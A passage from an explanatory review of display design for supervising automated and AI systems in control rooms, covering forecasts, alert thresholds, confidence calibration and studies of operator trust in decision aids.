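The display can also put the expected reading next to the actual one, for example "tank level: expected 71–73%, actual 66%". This helps operators find faults in the sensors as well as in the process. *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental control system for a robotic lander on an icy moon such as Europa. Its fault detector uses a model of the lander's arm that takes in the joint positions the controller commanded, the positions the motor encoders reported, and the arm's position in a camera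 image. If the encoder readings match the command but the camera shows the arm somewhere else, the encoders may be wrong. An operator who compared only the command and the encoder readings would miss this.

These forecasts do not all need to be on the screen all the time. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving fuller information about reasons and predictions during planning or when uncertainty is high, and shorter cues about the current state during execution. It also suggests giving less information to people who know the task well, because they can infer what the system will do from small cues. This is a design proposal, not an experimental finding, and it fits routine work better than emergencies. The coolant leak is both uncertain and urgent, so the operator would need to see the time to the limit even if nothing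 else fit on the screen.

### Why old forecasts should stay on the screen

Many systems recalculate their forecasts every few seconds, which keeps the forecasts accurate but can hide their failures. Suppose a system predicts at 10:00 that the tank level will steady by 10:03. At 10:03 the level is still falling, and the system now predicts it will steady by 10:06. The first forecast was wrong, but the screen shows only the new curve, which starts at the current level and soon flattens out. The operator would have to remember the earlier curve to notice the error.

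The remedy is to leave the earlier forecast on the screen as a faint line and draw the actual readings over it. If the software keeps adjusting its model to match a drifting sensor, the expected and actual readings will agree however far the sensor drifts, so at least one of the displayed expectations should come from an earlier forecast that the system has not revised.

### An air traffic control agent

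Air traffic controllers rely heavily on prediction because they have to separate aircraft before they come close. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a rule-based agent for airspace in which aircraft follow fixed, GPS-guided routes. Mallard makes an efficient plan for each aircraft, then simulates all the plans together up to an hour ahead. It repeats the simulation with different winds and slower pilot responses. It also checks what would happen if radio contact failed and every aircraft continued without instructions for 15 minutes.

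If two aircraft would come too close, Mallard identifies the type of conflict and tries standard solutions in a fixed order, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes or having one descend. It simulates the whole sector again after each change, because solving one conflict may create another. It accepts the first plan that is safe for everyone. If it finds none after combining up to three changes, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller. The cycle repeats every few seconds.

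Mallard ties its actions to conditions instead of clock times. For example, it plans "turn when lateral separation exceeds 5 nautical miles" rather than "turn at 14:23". If the wind delays an aircraft, the turn happens later and the plan still makes sense. Each action also has a completion condition, which lets Mallard detect that a pilot has responded late or that an aircraft has not climbed as instructed. However, a controller cannot tell from a condition when to expect the action, so the display has to estimate where the aircraft will be when the condition is met.

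Kent and colleagues propose two displays. The operational display shows the intended trajectories of all aircraft, the points along them where Mallard expects to act, instructions ready for the controller to review and issue, and conflict alerts with suggested solutions. It shows the logic behind the choice of strategy only when controllers ask for it. The more detailed display, meant for training and validation, lets controllers replay how Mallard classified each conflict and what it changed. One example shows two aircraft that will come too close in about 13 minutes, when one descends through the other's level. The controller can move along a timeline to confirm the problem.

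This seems a sensible division. A controller can judge whether two trajectories stay apart without knowing which strategy produced them. But the trajectories come from the same simulation that Mallard used to choose the plan, so if the simulation's wind data are wrong, an unsafe plan can look safe on the screen. The controller could discover this only when aircraft started to deviate from their predicted paths. The plan may also change every few seconds, but nothing on the proposed operational display marks a plan that has changed since the controller last looked.

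Kent and colleagues built prototypes of both displays but had not yet tested them with controllers. Active UK controllers and instructors went through Mallard's decision logic in example scenarios and found it broadly similar to their own. This is an encouraging sign for the logic, but it does not show that a controller using the operational display would notice a bad plan in time.

### Changes in the process, the conclusion and the mode

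No one can watch every forecast continuously, so the display should draw attention to critical transitions, the changes that an operator needs to know about. (In the theory of dynamical systems, the same term refers to tipping points, where a small change pushes a system into a different state.) For an operator, these changes can occur in three places:

| What changes | Example | What the operator needs to see |
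|---|---|---|
| The process | A steady tank level starts to fall | When it started, how fast it is falling and the time to the limit |
| The system's leading conclusion | The diagnosis changes from a faulty sensor to a leak | The old and new diagnoses, and the reading that made the difference |
| The system's mode or plan | The software loses an input and switches to a simpler model, or takes control of a valve | The current mode, what caused the change and what the system will do next |

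The diagnosis and the process can change independently. A late laboratory result can change the leading diagnosis even though nothing in the plant has changed. The process can also change while the diagnosis stays the same, and this may be the most important case to show. If the tank level starts falling and the system still attributes the problem to a faulty sensor, either the evidence supports that diagnosis or the system has missed something.

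Mode changes are the easiest to overlook because they happen inside the software and may not immediately affect the plant. The lander interface that Touma and colleagues describe includes a live diagram of the controller's steps, so operators can see when it moves from one task to the next. But a lander on Europa could contact Earth for only about 40 hours in each 85-hour orbit, so operators would learn about many changes afterwards and need a record of when and why each one happened. Control-room operators also need this record if they have been looking at another screen.

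### Software designed to act unseen

The critical transition on the two Boeing 737 MAX flights that crashed was a change of mode, when the flight-control software MCAS became active without alerting the pilots.

This was a deliberate design choice. According to Skraaning and colleagues, early design documents show that Boeing considered a light to warn pilots if MCAS failed, but not one to show that it was active. Boeing later came to consider MCAS part of the speed trim system and combined the warning with that system's failure indicator. Emails between the developers and the regulator called for removing MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. One motive, recorded in Boeing's meeting minutes, was that presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". The designers may also have worried about giving pilots too many indications, though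 the investigations do not document this motive well.

A failure light can warn pilots only if the software detects a failure, and MCAS was responding as designed to a false reading. An activation message such as "MCAS trimming nose down: angle of attack too high" would not have required the software to detect a fault. It would have given the pilots a claim they could check against the aircraft's actual attitude and speed.

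It is less certain that such a message would have prevented the accidents. Skraaning and colleagues believe that seeing into the automation could have helped the pilots tremendously, but they also say the cockpit interface may have overloaded pilots and obscured problems, in which case the pilots might not have read another message. They also ask whether silent operation might have been safe if MCAS had required consistent readings from several sensors. This requirement would have made false activation less likely, though not impossible.

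### Flagging the decisions that matter most

A system that makes hundreds of choices an hour needs a rule for which ones to bring to the operator's attention. One approach is to flag the moments when a wrong choice would be costly. Many agents learn by reinforcement, which means trial and error with rewards, and estimate an action value Q(s, a) for each available action. This is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. The importance of a state is the difference between its best and worst action values:

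I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) used this formula to choose video clips that would show people how an agent behaves. Earlier researchers had used it to decide when one agent should advise another. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia et al., 2018) used the difference between the best value and the average. The table compares these two rules with a simpler one, the gap between the best action and the second best.

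| Action values | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 9 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 10, 2, −50 | 60 | 22.7 | 8 |
| 10, 9, 9, −50 | 60 | 15.5 | 1 |

In the top row any choice will do, while in the middle row the wrong one could be disastrous. The bottom row adds one terrible option to the top row's situation, such as draining the entire cooling system, which nobody would choose. Almost every moment in a power station includes an option like that, so a display using either published rule would flag almost everything. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem. Using the gap between the best and second-best actions avoids it, but that gap would be zero for values of 10, 10 and −50, where a slip could still be disastrous.

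The flag marks a decision as worth checking because an error would have serious consequences. A large spread does not mean that the system is unsure. With values of 10, 2 and −50, the best action is clear if the values are right.

Amir and Amir tested their rule with 40 people, who watched five short clips of each of two agents playing a version of Pac-Man and chose which agent should play on their behalf. People's odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times higher with clips of important moments than with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. A second experiment with 48 people again found an advantage over random clips, and showed that removing near-duplicate clips helped people distinguish the two weakest agents. But people's confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose better with the important clips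 than with the random ones but were no more confident.

Huang and colleagues came closer to the operator's problem by asking when people would take control from a simulated self-driving car. Their 60 participants saw two driving policies with similar crash rates, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations. Some participants watched each policy in ten critical states, while others watched a minute of ordinary driving or randomly selected states. All then rated how likely they would be to take over in various situations. Only those who had seen the critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take over from the worse policy.

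These participants were also less willing to take over from either policy than participants in the other two groups. Seeing the critical states therefore made people more trusting in general as well as better at telling the two policies apart. In an earlier experiment with the video game Pong, almost half of the people who had seen the agent act correctly in critical states still said they would take over in similar ones, so seeing good behaviour doesn't necessarily stop unnecessary interventions.

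A more serious safety limitation of the rule is that the action values are the agent's own estimates, so the agent will not flag a danger it does not recognise. Huang and colleagues therefore advise the supervisor to take over when she considers a situation critical and the agent does not. For example, a car may treat a pedestrian on a marked crossing as critical but not a pedestrian crossing elsewhere. To follow this advice during operation, she would need to see the agent's estimate of importance continuously, because a display that shows only alerts would be blank when the agent misses a danger.

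### Later tests of the rule

*HIGHLIGHTS* is still a common point of comparison. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which summarises agents' behaviour in text, calls the version that removes near-duplicates a standard benchmark. Other researchers have tried to improve on it by relying less on the agent's own estimate of which states matter. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, selected states where two agents disagreed about the best action, and found that people identified the better agent more successfully from these states than from *HIGHLIGHTS* summaries. A control room could similarly run a second, independently built system and flag disagreements. This would catch a danger that only one system had recognised, but not one that both had missed.

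People can also choose what to look at. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users request clips of an agent by describing what happens in them, for example a car that starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. People with some knowledge of AI were better at finding an agent's faults with these requests than with a fixed summary. They also formed their own hypotheses about the agent and tested them. This kind of questioning seems well suited to training and reviews, but an operator dealing with a leak has little time for it.

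*CARL* (2025) applies a related measure to an agent that searches for information to answer questions. It resamples the agent's action at a given point and measures how much the final reward varies, rather than comparing the best and worst actions. Of 294 states from 70 tasks, more than half had almost no effect on the outcome, while about 10% had a large effect. Because the samples are actions the agent might really take, a disastrous option it would never choose does not inflate the result. *CARL* uses the measure to make training more efficient, not to alert anyone, and running the task to the end after every sample would often be too slow for a live display. But if most decisions by plant software also have little effect on the outcome, a display could leave them out without losing much useful information.

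The experiments with people all used recordings or still scenes, and in most of them participants judged an agent in advance. The results support using important moments in training, but no experiment has tested whether live flags would help an operator catch a wrong decision or just interrupt her.

### Raising and withdrawing an alert

Changes in the leading conclusion need a different rule. The obvious one is to show a leak alert whenever the probability of a leak is above some threshold. In the engine example, the probability starts at 0.2 and changes as the software takes in the pressure, temperature and flow readings. A single threshold of 0.55 makes the alert appear, disappear and reappear, while separate thresholds for raising and withdrawing it keep it steady:

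| Latest reading | Probability of a leak | One threshold at 0.55 | Raise at 0.6, withdraw below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | Off | Off |
| Pressure falling | 0.67 | On | On |
| Temperature steady | 0.50 | Off | On |
| Flow slightly high | 0.60 | On | On |

If an alert flickers, the operator may see it while it is off and conclude that the problem has gone away, or may learn to ignore it. The lander interface could have this problem because it shows sampling sites in green if the estimated chance of success is at least 80% and in orange from 60% to 79%. An estimate that wavered around 80% would keep changing the colour.

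The gap between the thresholds determines how much contrary evidence it takes to withdraw an alert. A probability of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1, and 0.4 means odds of about 0.67 to 1, so the odds have to fall by a factor of 2.25. A steady temperature only halves the odds of a leak, so it could not by itself cancel an alert that the system had only just raised.

The thresholds should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 are centred on even odds, which makes sense if a missed leak and a false alert are equally harmful. If missing a leak is four times as harmful, an alert is worthwhile at any probability above 0.2. To resist flickering equally well around that point, the system would raise the alert at about 0.27 and withdraw it below about 0.14.

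With two thresholds, the alert depends on earlier probabilities as well as the current one. At a probability of 0.5, the alert is on if the probability has fallen from 0.67 and off if it has risen from 0.2. At 0.45, the system may still be showing a leak alert although it now assigns a higher probability to a faulty sensor. The display should therefore show the current probability next to the alert. Another way to stop flickering is to wait until the probability has stayed above the threshold for, say, 30 seconds, but this would delay every genuine alert by the same amount.

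Plans can flicker too, and Mallard has a similar safeguard. Once it has moved an aircraft to the right to avoid a conflict, it may increase the offset but not reverse it until the aircraft have passed each other. This stops the agent from switching between incompatible solutions, so the controller doesn't see a trajectory that keeps changing sides. The restriction can also keep the aircraft on the right after moving left has become the better choice, so the controller should be able to see that it is in force and what will end it.

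## Showing how confident the system is

A probability beside an alert can help the operator decide which conclusions to check first, but only if it is higher when the system is more likely to be right. If the system makes as many errors at 95% as at 55%, an operator who checks the 55% conclusions first will leave half the errors until later. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether even an accurate probability helps. A simple calculation of when a low probability should change a decision explains much of the conflict.

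### Where the figure comes from

In the engine example, the 60% probability of a leak came from starting odds and likelihood ratios. A neural network usually gives each possible fault a score z and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature, T, is normally 1. At this setting, scores of 2 for a leak and 0 for a sensor fault give a leak a probability of 88%. Large networks are often overconfident, because training keeps pushing the probability of the right answer towards 100% on examples they have already learned. A common remedy is to adjust T after training, using cases the network wasn't trained on. At T = 2, the same scores give a leak a probability of 73%, and it remains the leading diagnosis.

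Engineers can also train several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and compare their answers. Suppose five models all estimate the probability of a leak at 0.6. Five others give 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, which also average 0.6. In the first case, the readings are probably ambiguous, so another measurement would help. In the second, the training data probably included few cases like this one, so the models extrapolate differently. A display that showed only the average would hide this difference. Even when the models agree, they can all be wrong, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

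Conformal prediction replaces the single figure with a list of the diagnoses the system cannot rule out. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate α, say 10%, and collects n past cases whose true cause is known. For each case, the software calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true cause, so a higher score means a worse prediction. It sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th. If that score is 0.75, the display lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.25. For the engine, it would list both a leak at 60% and a sensor fault at 40%, but only the leak if the probabilities were 85% and 15%.

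The list will include the true cause at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor, provided that new cases come from the same mix as the past ones. But the 90% is an average across all cases. If routine faults make up 95% of cases and the list covers 92% of them, it can miss almost half of the rare faults and still reach 90% overall. Operators have the least experience with these rare faults.

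### Measuring calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right at that confidence. To measure this, engineers group its conclusions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that turned out to be right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of conclusions in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

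Here n_b is the number of conclusions in group b and N is the total. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested a simulated ship-navigation aid called Caskade, which recommends turning left or right to avoid a collision. Its 32 turn recommendations came with these figures:

| Confidence shown | Recommendations | Right | Gap from the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
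| 65–69% | 12 | 7 (58%) | 8.7 points |
| 70–74% | 11 | 8 (73%) | 0.7 points |
| 75–80% | 9 | 9 (100%) | 22.5 points |

The expected calibration error is about 10 percentage points. The confidence figures rank the recommendations correctly but understate the differences in accuracy. Someone choosing between 67% and 77% would probably not guess that the 67% group contains five errors in twelve and the 77% group contains none.

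An overall calibration score can hide errors that cancel out. If a system displays 80% confidence for every diagnosis but is correct on 95% of sensor faults and 65% of leaks, and the two are equally common, it will look perfectly calibrated. Perfect calibration also does not make a confidence figure useful. A system that is right 75% of the time could display 75% every time, and the operator could not use that figure to tell which conclusions need checking.

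High confidence is hard to verify where real faults are rare. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1%, an engineer would need about 300 diagnoses in a row without an error, because a system with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of such a run (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Most of those diagnoses would have to come from a simulator, and a system that is well calibrated there may be overconfident in the plant.

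### Unfamiliar inputs

All these methods assume that new cases resemble old ones. A network trained to recognize only leaks and sensor faults has to divide 100% of the probability between them, even if the real problem is a jammed valve.

Calculating with likelihood ratios has the same weakness. Suppose a jammed valve produces a set of readings that would occur in one leak out of 1,250 and in one sensor fault out of 100,000. The likelihood ratio is 80, so the odds of a leak become 1/4 × 80 = 20, a probability of 95%. The readings fit neither explanation, and the probability is high only because they fit a sensor fault even worse than a leak.

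Alongside the system's confidence, a display can show how well the readings fit the best explanation, for example "leak 95%, but the readings are unusual for a leak". Models in an ensemble also tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, though not always. The National Academies committee asks for more research on how to show that an AI system is near the limits of what it can do, particularly when the system cannot detect those limits itself. The operator may then have to rely on her own knowledge of changes to the plant, such as a new pump or a sensor under repair.

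### Four kinds of uncertainty

Even an accurate figure is ambiguous if the operator does not know what it refers to. Endsley and Jones, whose model the National Academies describe, separate uncertainty in the data, in the interpretation, in the projection and in the decision. The coolant leak could involve all four:

| Uncertainty in | Example | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| The data | The level sensor may have drifted, or its last reading may be two minutes old | Check another sensor |
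| The interpretation | The readings fit a leak outside containment and a failed pump seal almost equally well | Look for a reading that would differ between them |
| The projection | The tank could reach its limit in 16 minutes or in 25 | Plan for the shorter time |
| The decision | The isolation valve may not close fully | Prepare to trip the reactor |

A display showing "90%" could mean any of these. Suppose the system is 90% sure where the leak is, and closing the valve stops a leak in that place 70% of the time. Closing the valve then has a 63% chance of solving the problem. An operator who thought the 90% applied to the recommended action would be much too optimistic, and might not prepare for it to fail.

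There is some evidence that specific information about uncertainty helps people reject wrong advice. In a study by Mercado and colleagues, cited by the National Academies, adding uncertainty information to a display that already showed an agent's reasoning improved correct rejections by 14% and the use of right advice by 2%. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, point out that this information was about the environment, such as the uncertain effect of fog on a vehicle's speed. It gave people a specific factor to consider, whereas an overall confidence figure gives only the chance that the advice is right.

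### Numbers, grades, alarms and trend lines

Showing confidence as a number preserves the most detail, but people do not necessarily use it well. Tatasciore and colleagues summarise experiments in which Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether images contained mostly blue or mostly orange dots. A decision aid showed its certainty as a numerical rating, a percentage or a likelihood ratio such as 39 to 1. None of these formats improved people's use of the aid.

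A grade such as "highly confident" is quicker to read than a probability but can cover very different cases. If the grade starts at 80%, it covers both a conclusion with a 19% chance of being wrong and one with a 1% chance. Operators may also guess wrongly where the grade starts, so the display or training has to give the probabilities each grade stands for.

A graded alarm adds at least one stage between "ok" and "too high", such as "potentially too high". Wiczorek and Manzey, also cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, found that people performed better with graded alarms than with on-off ones. Their participants, like most control-room operators, had more than one task to do. This may be why the grades helped, since people who don't have time to check every alarm need a way to choose among them. With only one task, they could check the evidence each time.

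A trend line shows how confidence has changed. A diagnosis that has stayed at 70% for ten minutes is different from one that has fallen from 95% to 70% in the last minute, because the fall means that recent readings contradict the diagnosis. The operator can look at what changed. The line is useful only if the system updates its confidence sensibly, because a line that jumps with every noisy reading would be distracting.

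Any of these formats takes attention from something else. Kunze and colleagues showed drivers an automated car's uncertainty as an animated heartbeat with a number. The drivers took over more safely, but their workload rose and they did worse at their other tasks. Adding sound may help people who are looking elsewhere. Shull's driving-simulator study, *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving*, found signs that three-stage confidence feedback with both sound and images led to better takeovers than images alone or no feedback.

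### An experiment with uncrewed vehicles

Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence and transparency together. They asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Each had a percentage weight, and environmental factors such as rain could change the values. An automated aid, the Recommender, proposed one vehicle as Plan A, which was right 75% of the time. The students had 25 seconds to accept it or choose Plan B, and they learned the right answer after each mission.

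For 100 missions, the students saw only how much weight the Recommender gave to each capability (low transparency). For the other 100, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each capability, which environmental factors it had included and how much it had added or subtracted for them (high transparency). These details exposed its errors, so if it had left out rain, the chart had no rain symbol, and if it had miscalculated the effect of rain, the chart showed the wrong amount. In 10% of the missions where the advice was right, the chart contained an error too small to affect the answer, so students could not rely on rejecting the advice whenever they spotted a mistake.

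Sixty-seven of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them, accurately, that these grades meant 90% and 60%. In every 100 missions, 45 of the 50 recommendations with the higher grade were right, as were 30 of the 50 with the lower grade. The other 64 students saw no grades.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c | Seconds per correct decision |
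|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency, no confidence | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | −0.23 | 11.9 |
| Low transparency, confidence shown | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | −0.27 | 11.4 |
| High transparency, no confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | −0.40 | 10.7 |
| High transparency, confidence shown | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | −0.39 | 10.7 |

High transparency helped students recognise right advice. It also made their correct decisions faster, reduced their workload and increased their trust. The chart exposed the Recommender's errors, but students did not reject significantly more of them. They accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations with either display.

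Tatasciore and colleagues describe the change in c as a greater bias towards agreeing, and warn that transparency may lead people to over-rely on wrong advice. Other experiments have also found greater agreement with transparent systems, but in this experiment the students did not accept more wrong advice. Under the formulas for d′ and c, if people accept more right advice and the same amount of wrong advice, d′ rises and c becomes more negative, so the bias here is the same improvement measured in another way. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice were equally harmful, the best c for a d′ of 2.18 would be about −0.50, and the students could have agreed even more. If accepting wrong advice were three times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the best c would be zero, and the students would already have been agreeing too readily.

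The Recommender was only modestly useful. In 20 practice missions without it, the students chose correctly about 83% of the time. With it, the figures in the table work out to 82% to 83% under low transparency and about 86% under high transparency. Even this comparison may overstate how much the Recommender helped, because the students did the practice missions first, when they had the least experience.

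Showing confidence had no significant overall effect on any measure, but the students did pay attention to it. With high transparency, they rejected 75% of the wrong recommendations with the lower grade and 67% of those with the higher one. When the grade was lower, they also accepted less of the right advice (89%, compared with 93%), took longer to decide and rated their workload higher. The lower grade went with more caution about right and wrong advice alike, and the students' d′ did not differ significantly between the grades.

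The researchers hoped a low grade would prompt students to examine the chart when the Recommender was most likely to be wrong. If it did, the grades should have helped more when the chart was available, but there was no sign of this. The higher grade also made errors harder to catch. This is to be expected when a system has missed something, because what it missed can't lower its confidence.

### Pilots and icing

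McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, found a clear benefit from showing operators a system's confidence as it changes. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw a continuously updated graph of its confidence.

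The pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, they were less prone to follow wrong advice, but they commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right.

This strategy worked because the low-confidence advice was so often wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues report that the icing aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% when it was low. For their own Recommender, the figures were 90% and 60%.

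### When a low figure should change the decision

Take a choice between two options, with high and low confidence equally common. If the advice is right with probability p_high or p_low, the share of correct decisions is

accept everything: (p_high + p_low) / 2

reject all low-confidence advice: (p_high + 1 − p_low) / 2

The difference between them is ½ − p_low. Rejecting low-confidence advice therefore increases the number of correct decisions only if that advice is wrong more than half the time. The table shows the result for both sets of grades. Its last two rows assume an operator whose own judgement gives her a d′ of 2, about the level the students reached, and who always sets c to maximise the number of correct decisions.

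| Correct decisions | Grades right 90% and 60% of the time | Grades right 89% and 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 75% | 57% |
| Reject all low-confidence advice | 65% | 82% |
| Use own judgement, without the grades | 87.3% | 84.4% |
| Use own judgement and the grades | 88.8% | 89.9% |

An operator with good judgement of her own would gain at most 1.5 percentage points from the Recommender's grades. This is about the standard error of the difference between the two groups of students, so the experiment could easily have missed it. The same operator would gain 5.5 points from grades like those of the icing aid, and someone with no judgement of her own would gain 25.

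The students also underused the grades. For someone with a d′ of 2, c should differ between the two grades by (ln 9 − ln 1.5)/2, or about 0.9, because the odds that the advice is right are 9 to 1 at one grade and 1.5 to 1 at the other. This difference doesn't depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The students' c differed by only about 0.3.

Some of the large gain for the icing aid may have come from pilots correcting advice that a better aid would not have given. In a true two-way choice, a system that is right only 25% of the time at low confidence should recommend the other option. Its low-confidence advice would then be right 75% of the time, so rejecting it would do harm, and accepting all the advice would score 82% with no confidence display. Correcting bad advice does not explain why the pilots were more willing to reverse a response that was not working, which may be the more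 useful result for control rooms.

As with the thresholds for alerts, the limit of 50% changes if one mistake is more harmful than the other. If accepting wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the limit rises to 75%, so an operator with no other information should reject advice that is right 60% of the time. Often she can do better than simply accepting or rejecting the advice, for example by checking a second gauge.

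### Ships and cars

The navigation aid Caskade resembles the Recommender more than the icing aid, because even its least confident recommendations were right more than half the time. Pharmer and colleagues tested it online with 56 students, half of whom saw the confidence figures. Students who saw the figures followed 76.2% of the correct turn recommendations and 60.6% of the incorrect ones, while the other students followed 74.5% and 51.3%. None of the differences was statistically significant, and neither safety nor trust improved. Each student saw only eight incorrect recommendations, so a moderate effect on overreliance in either direction remains possible.

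Students followed Caskade in 81% of easy problems, 73% of moderate ones and 64% of difficult ones, although the researchers had expected them to rely on it more when a problem was difficult. The researchers suggest that feedback after each problem had taught students when Caskade tended to fail. If so, the figures shown to students added little to what they had already learned. Those figures also ranged only from 65% to 80%, which probably made them less useful.

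Explaining the system beforehand seemed to help more. In another experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that Caskade took account of the rule that ships should normally turn right and pass behind. The students followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, against the rule, compared with 48% in an earlier study. They also followed fewer of its wrong recommendations, 68% compared with 85%. But the algorithm had also changed between the studies, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

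Studies of automated driving have compared accurate confidence displays with inaccurate ones. *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* (Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues, 2016) put 34 volunteers in a moving simulator, where a notice appeared when the automation was working below its best but could still drive. When the notices perfectly matched the need to take over, fewer drivers responded late. When the match was poor and drivers could not see why the car was starting to drift, they were least likely to take over before the drift began, and some responded later. Tijerina and colleagues discuss this as a "cry wolf" effect, in which false warnings teach people to ignore true ones.

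Lee and Pitts's *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong* also used a driving simulator, with 20 participants. Drivers made more correct decisions about taking over, and trusted the system more, when its displayed confidence matched its reliability. The study is small, but together with the earlier one it suggests that a poorly calibrated display can do harm. Neither result shows that an accurate display is better than no display.

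### Confidence from language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. In a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the model's confidence. This works less well for free text, because the same diagnosis can be worded in many ways, which split the probability between them. Developers can instead ask the question several times and count how many answers agree, but a model may make the same mistake every time.

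They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This is the easiest figure to put on a screen, but the model generates it the same way as the rest of its text, and it may not match the token probabilities. Those probabilities can also become less reliable during training. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training, but less so after the later training that made it an assistant.

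Readers judge how sure a model is even when the display shows no confidence score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read those answers and their explanations. People overestimated how often the models were right. The models' internal confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people's confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

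When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These readers often had little knowledge of their own, unlike the students with the Recommender, so the models' confidence could add more. An operator who reads a fluent paragraph about a coolant leak may be in a similar position if she has no time to check it. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence would still not protect her from errors when that confidence is high.

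Language-model agents work in many steps, and the chance of an error grows with each one. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 67%. A display that showed 98% at every step would be calibrated, but the operator would also need the figure for the whole task before letting the agent act on the result.

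## Displays that combine status, reasoning and forecasts, and their effect on operators

Operators have to read evidence, forecasts and confidence on one screen in the same few minutes, so designers need to know what each adds to the others. Much of the research on this follows the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Skraaning and colleagues wrote in 2020 that SAT had dominated the human-factors literature on transparency for more than five years, but they did not find the evidence for it convincing.

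### The three levels of the SAT model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, started from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and listed what an agent should display to support each one. An agent here is software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence. For the coolant leak, the three levels might look like this:

| Level | What the agent shows | Coolant leak |
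|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | Diagnosis: leak outside containment. Proposed action: isolate the line |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account | Coolant is disappearing faster than the known outflows can account for, and there is no sign of water inside containment |
| 3 | Predicted consequences, the chance of success, and the uncertainty in both | Tank level below 50% within five minutes. If the line is isolated, the level should steady within one minute (63% chance) |

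In Endsley's model, each level of awareness builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues instead treat the levels of the SAT model as separate aspects that are not all needed in every situation. They suggest that the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough when time is short. For the leak, that would mean dropping the middle row. The operator could act sooner, but she would be unlikely to spot a wrong diagnosis until the tank level differed from the forecast.

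Showing the agent's constraints lets the operator correct any that are out of date. If the agent avoids a valve because its records list the valve as broken, an operator who knows that a technician repaired it this morning can tell the agent to ignore the constraint. If the screen shows only the plan, she may never learn that a better plan was available.

Chen and colleagues judge a display by hits and correct rejections, and they state that they do not expect transparency to increase trust. A display that reveals a system to be unreliable should make people trust that system less. They also list an outcome that neither measure covers, in which the operator rejects wrong advice but replaces it with another wrong answer. She might reject the leak diagnosis and blame a failed pump seal when the real problem is a jammed valve. This can't happen in an experiment with only two options, where rejecting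 the wrong one means choosing the right one, so such experiments may make rejection look safer than it is.

### A screen for a robot that carries supplies

The laboratory applied the model to the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot and makes its own way to a rally point. The robot weighs competing aims, such as completing the mission and saving resources for later, and then chooses an action such as moving forward, going around an obstacle or seeking cover. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by the model's developers, describes the screen and an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with four versions of it. Each version kept everything from the one before and added something:

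| Version | What it added |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | The robot's location and current goal |
| | Diamonds and triangles for what it perceives around it |
| | What it thinks the squad is doing |
| | Its resource levels |
| | The strongest current influence on its reasoning |
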